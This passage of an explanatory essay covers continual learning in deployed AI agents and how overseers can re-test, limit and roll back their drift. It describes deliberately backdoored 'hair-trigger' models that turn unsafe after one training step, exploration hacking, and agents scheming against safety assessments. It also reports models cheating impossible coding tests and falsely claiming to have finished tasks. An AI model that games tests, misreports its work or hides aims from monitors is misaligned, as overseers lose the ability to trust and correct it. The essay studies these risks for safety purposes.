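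A system can combine these levels. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, Pacchiardi and colleagues define learning in agents as updates to stored information, the weights or both. They exclude new versions that a developer releases and one-off fine-tuning that a user starts. This distinction matters less to an overseer, because an agent that a company fine-tunes every week also keeps changing after release.

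*Routed Continual Learning* (2026) gives the instructions for one system that writes notes after each task. The model may write up to three notes per task, each with one to three sentences of advice, and must leave out names, identifiers and literal values so that the advice applies to other tasks. Under these rules, a note about the additive would omit the yield and the run number, which the chemist needs to check the note.

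Notes can improve an agent whose weights never change. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents without a memory solved about 7% of the tasks, those with a memory built from their own experience solved about 10%, and those with a memory built from instruction solved about 17%. But agents that had solved a task after instruction solved it again only 65% of the time, compared with 88% for those that learned from experience. An agent can therefore improve on average while losing abilities it had earlier.

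Several agents can also share one set of notes. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 forum series, gives the example of several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, working from the same instruction file. If one agent wrongly records that an additive works, all the others may soon repeat the error.

Frequent weight updates are much rarer. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) describes two commercial examples. Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its developers train it on users' reactions to its suggestions and release a new version every 1.5 to 2 hours. This reduced the number of suggestions by 21% and raised the acceptance rate by 28%. In 2021 Lyft introduced a system that matches drivers with riders and learns from the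 results. The system added more than $30 million a year in revenue.

Both systems do one narrow job. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the AI governance research group Oxford AIGI, stated in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not yet reached frontier models. Developers still updated those models' weights in separate phases between releases.

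### Why test results expire

A system that keeps learning after release will behave differently over time and from one user to another. Testers normally examine the version that a developer is about to release and assume that its behavior will stay the same for everyone. But two laboratories that receive identical agents will have different ones a few months later, because the agents will have run different experiments. An agent's choices also affect what it learns next. If it decides early that one family of additives looks promising, it will test more of that family and learn little about the others.

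A system can get worse in several ways as it learns. Neural networks tend to overwrite old skills when they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to the training's purpose. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that brought up goblins more often after its developer rewarded a "nerdy" personality. They also note that current models can lose accuracy and become less likely to refuse harmful requests during long sessions, even though their weights don't change.

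Oxford AIGI describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. Many users who object to its refusals have legitimate reasons, so it gradually refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it. A laboratory agent could learn that people prefer confident answers and stop mentioning that a yield comes from a single run. Many of the documented cases of such changes involve ordinary fine-tuning, so they show that the changes are possible but not how often continual learning would cause them.

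*What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference talk, makes the same point about alignment methods, many of which assume a single model that does not change. Filters and monitors have this problem too if their developers tuned them to the released version. They may miss a new kind of error or keep flagging answers that the system now gets right.

### One update can undo a good test result

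In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) ask what testing a model before an update can establish about the updated model. They start with a list of forbidden answers to particular questions, and call a model aligned if it gives none of them. They call it robustly aligned for a particular set of training data if it still gives none after one gradient step on those data, whatever the size of the step. A gradient step adjusts the model's weights once, in the direction that reduces its error.

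They prove that, under mild conditions, alignment in this sense does not imply robust alignment, whatever the list of forbidden answers and the training data. A tester who sees only the model's answers cannot establish that it is robustly aligned, even with unlimited questions.

Models with different weights can give exactly the same answers but respond differently to further training. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another returns every input unchanged if its weights are 1 and 1, or 10 and 0.1. The two versions' outputs can't be used to tell them apart. Suppose both are then trained for one step to bring the output for an input of 1 closer to 0, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. The first version's output falls from 1 to 0.81, but the second's falls to −8.99. In a large network, someone could choose the weights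 so that the next training step makes the model produce a particular forbidden answer. Bakman and colleagues also prove that the number of forbidden answers a model can hide in this way can grow in proportion to its number of hidden parameters.

They then built fragile versions of two open models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. They trained each one to behave well with its current weights but misbehave after one gradient step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. The results for the fragile Llama model were as follows:

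| Test | Before the update | After one step on the Alpaca examples | After one step on school mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to harmful requests (AdvBench) | 95.4% | 8.5% | 92.3% |
| Correct answers to trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 54.9% | 6.2% | 54.9% |
| Score on private facts it should have forgotten | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The same step on the Alpaca examples barely changed the original Llama model, which went from 97.5% to 97.3% on the harmful requests. Other Alpaca examples damaged the fragile model almost as much as the ones used to build it. But the effect was weak for the mathematics problems, and Bakman and colleagues could not produce it with a step one-tenth the size.

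The researchers built these models deliberately and do not claim that ordinary training often produces the same fault. The result is therefore most worrying for a company that fine-tunes a model obtained from a source it does not trust. Because the theorem concerns tests made before the update, the company can still protect itself by updating a copy, testing it, and deploying it only if it passes. It has to repeat the test after every update.

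### A routine for the overseer

*Physical AI* (2026) recommends a similar procedure for robots and other embodied systems, in which developers log what happens in use, update the model offline, and test it on old tasks, new tasks, and safety constraints before they release it. The overseer of a research agent could follow the same steps.

| Step | Choices | Main cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
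| Keep a frozen copy | Weights alone, or also notes, tools and settings | Storage, and access to old versions | The copy's scores on a fixed test change |
| Log and review updates | Every update, a random sample, or those that affect a decision | Reviewers' time | The agent's behaviour changes but the log shows no reason |
| Re-test | After each update, on fixed dates, or after a warning sign | Writing and grading test prompts | The agent passes familiar questions but fails new ones |
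| Limit drift | A limit on errors, on changed answers or on the weights | Useful learning that the limit prevents | Users report more errors while the agent stays within the limit |
| Roll back | Delete a note, restore a recent version, or return to the original | Good lessons learned since then | The fault returns |

The frozen copy helps the chemist tell a change in the agent from a change in the laboratory. If both the agent and the copy get worse at predicting yields in the same week, a new batch of catalyst is a more likely cause than a bad update. Storing the copy is cheap, since the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at the common 16-bit precision. But if the company rents its model, the developer may withdraw the old version, and the company would then have only its own notes and settings.

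The chemist reviews a note by auditing the run behind it and checking that the run supports everything in the note. If the agents write 200 notes a day and each takes three minutes to review, reviewing them all takes ten hours. She could instead review every note that affects a recommendation, plus 20 chosen at random from all 200. If 5 of the 200 are wrong each day, the random sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one of them on a given day, and about a 93% chance over five days. For weight updates, she can log the training examples and settings, but probes and questions give only partial evidence of what the model learned from the examples.

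She should re-test the agent with the memory, tools and instructions it uses at work. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) also recommends varying the order in which the system receives information and the pauses between sessions. A change in the agent's tools, notes or workload is a good reason for an extra test. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) finds that these are the three things researchers most often recommend monitoring. She should turn learning off during the test, because the agent may otherwise learn to pass its tests without becoming more reliable.

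### How many prompts a re-test needs

Suppose the agent made a false claim in response to 1% of prompts at release, and the chemist wants to know whether the rate has risen to 2%. A test with 100 prompts is almost useless. An agent that still fails 1% of the time has about a 26% chance of failing at least twice, while one that fails 2% of the time has about a 40% chance of failing at most once.

The formula for comparing two success rates in a replication also works here. With a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, it gives

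prompts per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300.

She therefore needs about 4,600 answers, half from the frozen copy and half from the current agent. At one minute per answer, grading them takes about 77 hours. To detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, she would need about ten times as many answers.

Testing the current agent and the frozen copy on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. In the best case, the current agent fails every prompt that the frozen copy fails, plus some new ones. About 800 shared prompts are then enough, because six new failures with no improvements would rarely happen by chance. The saving is smaller if the two versions fail on different prompts.

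Frequent tests also produce false alarms. If the chemist tests the agent every week for a year and its behavior doesn't change, she should still expect two or three significant differences, counting apparent improvements. She can repeat each suspicious test with new prompts before she acts. Fully testing each version of a system updated every two hours would require about 28,000 graded answers a day, even if the frozen copy's results were already available. Without reliable automatic grading, the company should update its agent less often.

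### Limiting drift and undoing it

The chemist should decide before the test how much change she will accept. For instance, she might roll the agent back if a second test confirms a 2% failure rate, or if the agent loses more than 5 points on old tasks. A limit on how far the weights have moved is not enough by itself, since one small step ruined the fragile models.

Some limits on the weights do come with a proof. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate a range for each weight such that the model meets a chosen standard whenever all its weights stay within their ranges. If an update takes a weight outside its range, the method moves the weight back to the nearest allowed value. The guarantee holds whatever data or training method produced the update. The theorem about hair-trigger models doesn't rule out this guarantee, because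 the method examines the weights themselves.

The guarantee depends on a sample of test examples, so it needs a safety margin. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 3.9 percentage points. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10%, the company must therefore show that no permitted weights produce an error rate above 6.1% on the sample.

The method's bounds become looser as networks get deeper, which can leave the early layers almost unable to change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested it mainly on small image classifiers and on tasks such as detecting hate speech. The method guarantees only that a model meets the standard its user chose, on examples like those in the sample, so an agent could keep its old accuracy and still learn a false fact about the additive. A limit on the weights also doesn't prevent or correct errors in the agent's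 notes.

Notes are easier to undo than changes to a model's weights. The chemist can delete a false note, but the agent may already have copied it into a summary or planned ten experiments around it. Each note should list the notes and runs it draws on, so that she can find everything that depends on the error. Oxford AIGI points out that nobody knows how to reliably remove one lesson from a model's weights. It is safer to restore an earlier version of the model and train it again without the bad examples.

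After a rollback, the chemist also has to recheck the claims the agent has made since the last test it passed. If the agent makes 40 claims a week, she could have about 170 to recheck with monthly testing, compared with 40 with weekly testing. The company should account for this extra work when it sets the testing schedule.

### Continued training as a safeguard

Retraining can also correct drift, if it rewards the right thing. Buhl and colleagues rely on this in their debate-based safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use. Their example is an agent that does AI research in an isolated data centre. Developers first train it through debates until honesty, defined here as giving correct answers, is its best strategy. After release, they continue to hold debates about each of its answers and actions, and retrain it on the verdicts at regular intervals. Retraining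 thus keeps rewarding the agent for being correct, as in the original training, even when the questions change. Retraining could make the drift worse if developers instead rewarded the agent for satisfying users.

The argument applies only when a few mistakes cannot do much harm. Buhl and colleagues write ρ for the most that a single decision can cost and k for the number of decisions between retrainings. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, is at most proportional to

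ρ × k × √T.

If one bad recommendation costs the company at most $2,000 and it retrains the agent after every 50 recommendations, the agent could lose the company up to $100,000 before the next retraining. Retraining after every 10 would reduce this to $20,000. The bound on total loss grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average loss per decision falls as the agent keeps learning.

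No real training objective is perfect, and the argument needs several other assumptions. The debates have to reward correct answers, which requires judges without systematic errors and debaters that can handle arguments with hidden flaws. The agent must also try the strategies that would earn high rewards. A dishonest agent could avoid them on purpose so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues do not yet know how to rule this out reliably, and say that nobody can currently make a strong case for safety based on their sketch.

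If the judges trust a false ultraviolet reading, each retraining will strengthen the agent's false belief in the additive. Each retraining is also an update, so the company should test the new version before using it.

### The dispute over learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), an influential case for continual learning, reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argued that imitating human data limits what AI systems can discover. They argued that future agents should learn mainly from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on measured consequences. For example, a fitness assistant might be rewarded when its user's resting heart rate improves. People's feedback could correct the reward if it led to bad behaviour.

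Behdin and colleagues argue that a system should keep learning after release if it still receives a trustworthy measure of success and the world is too complex for a fixed policy to be optimal. Conditions and people's goals change, new situations arise, and the system's own actions alter what happens next. The researchers answer the objection that a fixed system is safer by arguing that it also becomes less reliable as the world changes. For example, a fixed agent might keep recommending an additive that stopped working when the company changed catalysts. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback version that can take over if the learning system behaves unexpectedly.

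Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, replied to Silver and Sutton that their plan leaves the alignment problem unsolved. A capable agent that learns to maximise the rewards in their plan could find it useful to deceive or pressure the people who provide the feedback. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that developers can choose training tasks carefully before release but have much less control over what a system encounters in use. People who bill by the hour may become less honest about their time, and an agent with similar incentives might change in the same way. An agent could also reconsider its goals while working and store its conclusions in a shared memory, where other agents might adopt them.

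According to the forum series, these risks are much greater when a system's weights can change without limit and nobody can read the changes. Text notes are safer in this respect, but they may not be enough for the most ambitious research. Byrnes, quoted in the series, doubts that language models can keep inventing whole new fields, and says that if they can, they will need to update their weights. The series also describes benefits of continued learning. Developers could correct bad behaviour soon after they see it, and an agent that remembers its past actions might explain them better.

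The evidence for continual learning comes mainly from narrow systems whose mistakes do little harm and are noticed quickly. A programmer can reject a bad suggestion from Cursor Tab within seconds, but a chemical company might need months of production to learn that an additive ruins its catalyst. The case against continual learning relies largely on arguments and analogies, with few experiments on agents that have learned on the job for a long time. However, learning from consequences can go wrong without any deception, since an agent rewarded for the measured yield may learn to choose additives that distort the measurement.

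A sensible compromise for the company would be to let the agent write notes every day, with review, and to update its weights only as often as the chemist can test the result. If conditions changed between updates, its advice would be a few weeks out of date, but that is usually less risky than following advice from an untested version.

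## Claims that cannot be tested before someone must act on them

The chemist can heat a few milligrams of her mixture to find out whether it explodes, because an explosion that small does no harm. Some claims can't be tested harmlessly. Suppose an AI developer has built a model more capable than any before it, and wants to know whether the model will stay under control once it runs much of the company's research. The decisive test is to give the model that role, but if it doesn't stay under control, the developer will find out too late.

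A leading proposal is to have today's AI agents research the question in advance. Their conclusion would be knowledge acquired after pretraining, since their pretraining data contain nothing about a model that did not yet exist. The developer would then have to decide whether to act on it.

### How a false verdict of "safe" could survive

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe the plan as a chain in which agents of generation N work with human researchers to study how to make generation N+1 safe. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, meaning that it does not covertly and strategically pursue a hidden objective. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2.

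Even if Agent N is not sabotaging the research, they think the plan could produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong, because nobody can directly measure whether Agent N+1 would do something terrible if it had the chance. Researchers have to measure stand-ins, such as its answers on honesty tests, its internal activations, or the behaviour of weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. Somebody must then judge how much a good result on a stand-in implies about the real system.

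Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, though people can still be good at judging it, as they are at recognising a bus in a photograph. In a hard-to-supervise one, people make systematic errors of judgement. Their example is that most nineteenth-century physicists believed light was carried by a medium called the luminiferous aether, although there was little evidence for it. Physicists gave up the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. In most sciences such errors are tolerable because later experiments expose them, but an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before any later experiment takes place.

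Human safety research has the same weakness, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to spot. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might reveal a test's purpose to the model being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py". Agents can produce far more work than anyone can review carefully, and people may not be able to understand some of their arguments. If agents also start to design the measures of safety, a flaw in one measure will affect all the research that relies on it.

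Their argument is theoretical, and the present-day evidence for it is weaker than its conclusion requires. They cite developers' own reports that, on coding tasks with no honest solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People caught these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, an expert grader also caught the unsupported conclusion about detectors, but he knew the question from his own research. Nobody will have spent months studying a newly built successor.

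Part of the problem may also be easier than it looks. An engineer who tests robots and other physical systems replied to Bowkis and colleagues that testers can list the situations that matter and measure how many they have covered, which turns part of a vague judgement into a number. The engineer concedes that this doesn't help with systems that behave differently when someone is measuring them, or with combining evidence.

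### Ten papers with one assumption in common

Even if every paper is sound, the developer can make a mistake when combining their evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by Agent N, each giving some evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of how AI models come to behave as they do, so if the theory is wrong, all ten may be worthless.

They give no figures, but it is easy to see how large the effect can be. Suppose each paper reports a favourable result, which a safe system would produce 75% of the time and an unsafe one 25% of the time. Each paper then favours "safe" by 3 to 1. If the papers are independent, the odds multiply:

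3¹⁰ = 59,049 to 1.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is false, and that each result would then appear 75% of the time whether or not the system is safe. Compared with a safe system, an unsafe one produces all ten favourable results 1/59,049 as often if the theory is true, and just as often if it is false. The combined odds are therefore

1 / (0.8 × 1/59,049 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 5 to 1.

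For a developer who started at even odds, the chance that the system is unsafe is 1 in 6. If she had treated the papers as independent, she would have put it at about 1 in 59,000.

| Favourable papers | Odds if independent | Odds if the shared theory has a 20% chance of being false | Odds if that chance is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 4.4 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
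| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 50 to 1 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 5 to 1 | 50 to 1 |

After the third paper, further papers of the same kind are hardly worth funding. A single study that tested the theory itself and cut the chance that it is false to 2% would provide more evidence than any number of them. Drawing on different theories also helps. Five papers based on one theory and five on another, each theory with a 20% chance of being false, give about 24 to 1, as long as the two theories do not fail for the same reason.

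Ten successes out of ten are also a mild warning, because tests that cannot tell safe from unsafe would give good results every time. Starting from even odds, ten successes raise the chance that the theory is false from 20% to 33%.

In practice, it is hard to know what the papers share. Two papers that use the same technique are easy to spot, but Bowkis and colleagues expect other links to go unnoticed. Copies of one model share weights and training data, and the human reviewers share biases. The links can also change suddenly. If Agent N+1 learns to influence its own training, every paper that relies on the assumption that it can't will fail at the same time.

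Another reader compared this with the models that banks used before 2008 to price bundles of loans. Analysts estimated how often borrowers would default together using data from years when house prices had only risen, so each model looked right until prices fell. The reader doubts that better ways of combining the evidence would have helped, since all of it reflected one view of the market. The 20% in the example could have the same problem. If the people who supply that figure all believe the theory, they will probably put it too low, so the developer should also ask researchers who reject the theory.

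A third reply is that Bowkis and colleagues worry too much about overconfidence. People know that AI research contains errors, so they will trust it less, and millions of AI-written papers may persuade them only as much as thousands of human-written ones would. The main harm would then be wasted effort. This is plausible, but a developer would need to discount the papers as a group, which requires noticing what they have in common. If she only discounts each of the ten papers separately, from 3:1 to 2:1, she still arrives at 1,024:1 overall.

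Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that record which uncertain claims depend on which others, as one tool for this. An agent could simplify the diagram by picking out a few key papers, but the developer would then have to trust its choice. To avoid this, they suggest compressing the research into a few new outputs. They think debate does not yet solve the problem, because it usually breaks a claim into steps of a deductive argument, whereas the parts of a safety assessment are correlated probabilities.

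### Starting with research that experiments can check

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful, mainly because he thinks much safety research is easier to judge than the final verdict. He sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some aims to improve a number, such as the benchmark scores for the ten kinds of bad behaviour that Chen and colleagues' agents reduced. Some resembles ordinary science, where people can run another experiment, test a prediction or check the mathematics. He calls the rest conceptual research. As in philosophy, people can only think and argue about its claims, and they often keep disagreeing.

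He would first automate the kinds of research that can be checked, then use large amounts of that research to find better ways of judging conceptual research. For example, researchers could ask physicists from other fields to reach recent string theory results with the help of a model that has never seen them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether a given oversight method helps people find more of them. Or they could train a model on easy problems, check how it does on harder ones that people can still grade, and use the pattern to predict how it will do on problems that nobody can grade.

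This would help with correlated evidence when the shared assumption can be tested. A theory of how models behave makes predictions about today's models, and agents could test thousands of those predictions quickly and cheaply. If the predictions held, the developer would have good reason to lower the 20%, at least for models like those tested.

Carlsmith's method helps less with the last step, combining different kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk. He says himself that this step makes a safety case partly conceptual, and it is also where the ten papers caused problems. His method also assumes that whatever works on string theory or on moderately hard problems will work on the question of whether a more capable model is scheming. If every part of the assessment relies on this assumption, it limits the odds just as the shared theory did. Carlsmith notes that researchers can start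 again when an error spoils an attempt to make AI more capable, but they might not get to "try again" after a critical flaw in a safety case.

### Advisers trained on questions with known answers

In *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*, Clymer (2025) tries to answer a related objection, that people who cannot judge safety research will only train AI systems to repeat their own mistakes. He proposes rewarding agents for how they reason, not for agreeing with the grader. Graders would assess whether an agent changes its mind sensibly in response to new evidence and identifies the important uncertainties. They would use questions on which they have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and avoid ones like whether guns should be legal.

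The developer would train several agents in slightly different ways to form a "parliament of advisors". When asked whether to deploy a new model, the agents would do the equivalent of many months of research and debate, then give a joint answer. Clymer does not expect a perfect answer, but he thinks the developer should follow it if it is better than the one people would otherwise reach.

The developer could test the advisers by leaving everything after 2020 out of the training data, then checking whether they forecast later events better than people can and how much of the safety research of 2020 to 2025 they rediscover. This would test acquired knowledge because the answers exist but the advisers have never seen them. It would be expensive, since the developer may have to train a separate model on the older data.

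In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, Clymer says that the plan fails if the agents are badly misaligned to begin with, and that developers need other research to rule this out. His critics doubt that they can. In the discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of such plans, objected that training an AI on human verdicts teaches it to find the flaws in those verdicts. Another commenter said that developers who train away the signs of deception mostly won't know whether they have removed the deception or only the signs. Clymer agreed that this calls for great care, and suggested training against one detection tool and checking the effect with another. This check could still fail, because both tools can miss the same deception for the same reason.

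The correlation problem also applies to the advisers. Five advisers that start from one pretrained model and have graders from one company may agree because they are right or because they share a blind spot, and good scores on old questions do not show which. Suppose an adviser gives ten related events a 90% chance each, and over many such sets about 90% of the events happen. Its forecasts look well calibrated, but the chance that none of the ten events happens is one in ten billion if they are independent, and 10% if either all of them happen or none do. A safety assessment depends on this difference, which a test that scores each forecast separately cannot detect.

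The developer should therefore also ask for joint forecasts, such as the probability that at least eight of the ten events fail, and score those. Bowkis and colleagues similarly suggest testing agents on collections of correlated events. Such a test needs many separate groups of events, because ten events that move together provide little more evidence than one. However much data they collect, researchers can test the advisers only on questions that have since been answered, and those may be easier than the question of whether a new model is hiding its aims, or at least different in kind.

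### Choosing between acting, waiting, testing and declining

An overseer who cannot settle a claim still has to do something about it. If the only choice is between acting on the claim and declining, the decision depends on two amounts. G is what she gains by acting if the claim is true, and L is what she loses by acting if it is false. Acting is better on average when

odds that the claim is true > L / G.

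Weak evidence is sometimes enough to justify acting on a claim. Suppose an agent warns that a tank at the chemical plant will burst tonight. Emptying the tank would cost $50,000 and a burst would cost $5 million, so the company should empty it if the warning has more than a 1% chance of being right.

Acting on a false claim of safety usually loses more than acting on a true one gains. Suppose the current agent has written the ten papers about its successor, which would run the plant at night without supervision. The company would gain $10 million if the successor is safe and lose $100 million if it is not, so it needs odds of at least 10 to 1 that the successor is safe. If the company treats the papers as independent, it calculates odds of 59,049 to 1 and goes ahead. If it accounts for the theory the papers share, the odds are only 5 to 1, and it should not go ahead.

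The company also has options between going ahead and giving up. It could let the successor run one small production line, with a person approving every change. It could wait a year and lose $6 million of the gain, but by then the experience of other plants will have settled the question. Or it could pay for a better test, for a total of $2 million including the cost of the delay. Suppose the test passes 90% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones, and the company deploys the successor only if it passes.

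| Option | Average result if safe | Average result if unsafe | Average at odds of 5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | +$10 million | −$100 million | −$8.3 million |
| Act on a smaller scale | +$2 million | −$4 million | +$1.0 million |
| Wait a year | +$4 million | $0 | +$3.3 million |
| Buy the test | +$7 million | −$12 million | +$3.8 million |
| Decline | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The test is the best choice here, and would remain so at any total cost below $2.5 million, provided it is independent of the ten papers. If it relied on the same theory as the papers, it would pass an unsafe system about as often as a safe one. A company that trusted it would then lose $9.5 million on average, more than it would lose by acting at once. Before paying for the test, the company should ask what would make both the papers and the test wrong.

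Part of the money could go towards testing the reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with its own agents, tries to find them. If the reviewers find 30 of 40 planted errors, the company knows that a clean review is far from a guarantee that a paper has no errors. The reviewers may miss a larger share of real errors, because those may not resemble the planted ones.

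Waiting is worthwhile only if new evidence will arrive in the meantime, and it has drawbacks besides lost profit. Carlsmith's main reason for automating safety research is that AI capabilities may advance too fast for human researchers to keep up, so a developer who waits alone could be overtaken. He supports efforts to slow development and thinks they matter a great deal, but considers it unwise to count on a long pause.

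A small-scale trial limits the damage and can reveal ordinary incompetence. It is much weaker evidence about scheming, because a system with a hidden objective has a strong reason to behave well on one production line if that will get it control of the whole plant. The company can keep the successor on that one line for as long as this is worthwhile, but it should not treat each month without incident as strong evidence that the system can be trusted with more.

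The averages in the table make sense for a company that can survive its worst outcome. An AI developer may face a loss that is thousands of times larger than the gain and falls mostly on other people. If L is 10,000 times G, the developer needs odds of more than 10,000 to 1. Ten independent papers would be enough. Papers that share a theory could be enough only if the chance that the theory is false were below 1 in 10,000, however many papers the agents wrote. It is hard to see how evidence about today's models could justify a figure that small for a more capable one. The developer should then decline, or confine the system to work in which mistakes can be undone, until it has a test that does not depend on the theory.
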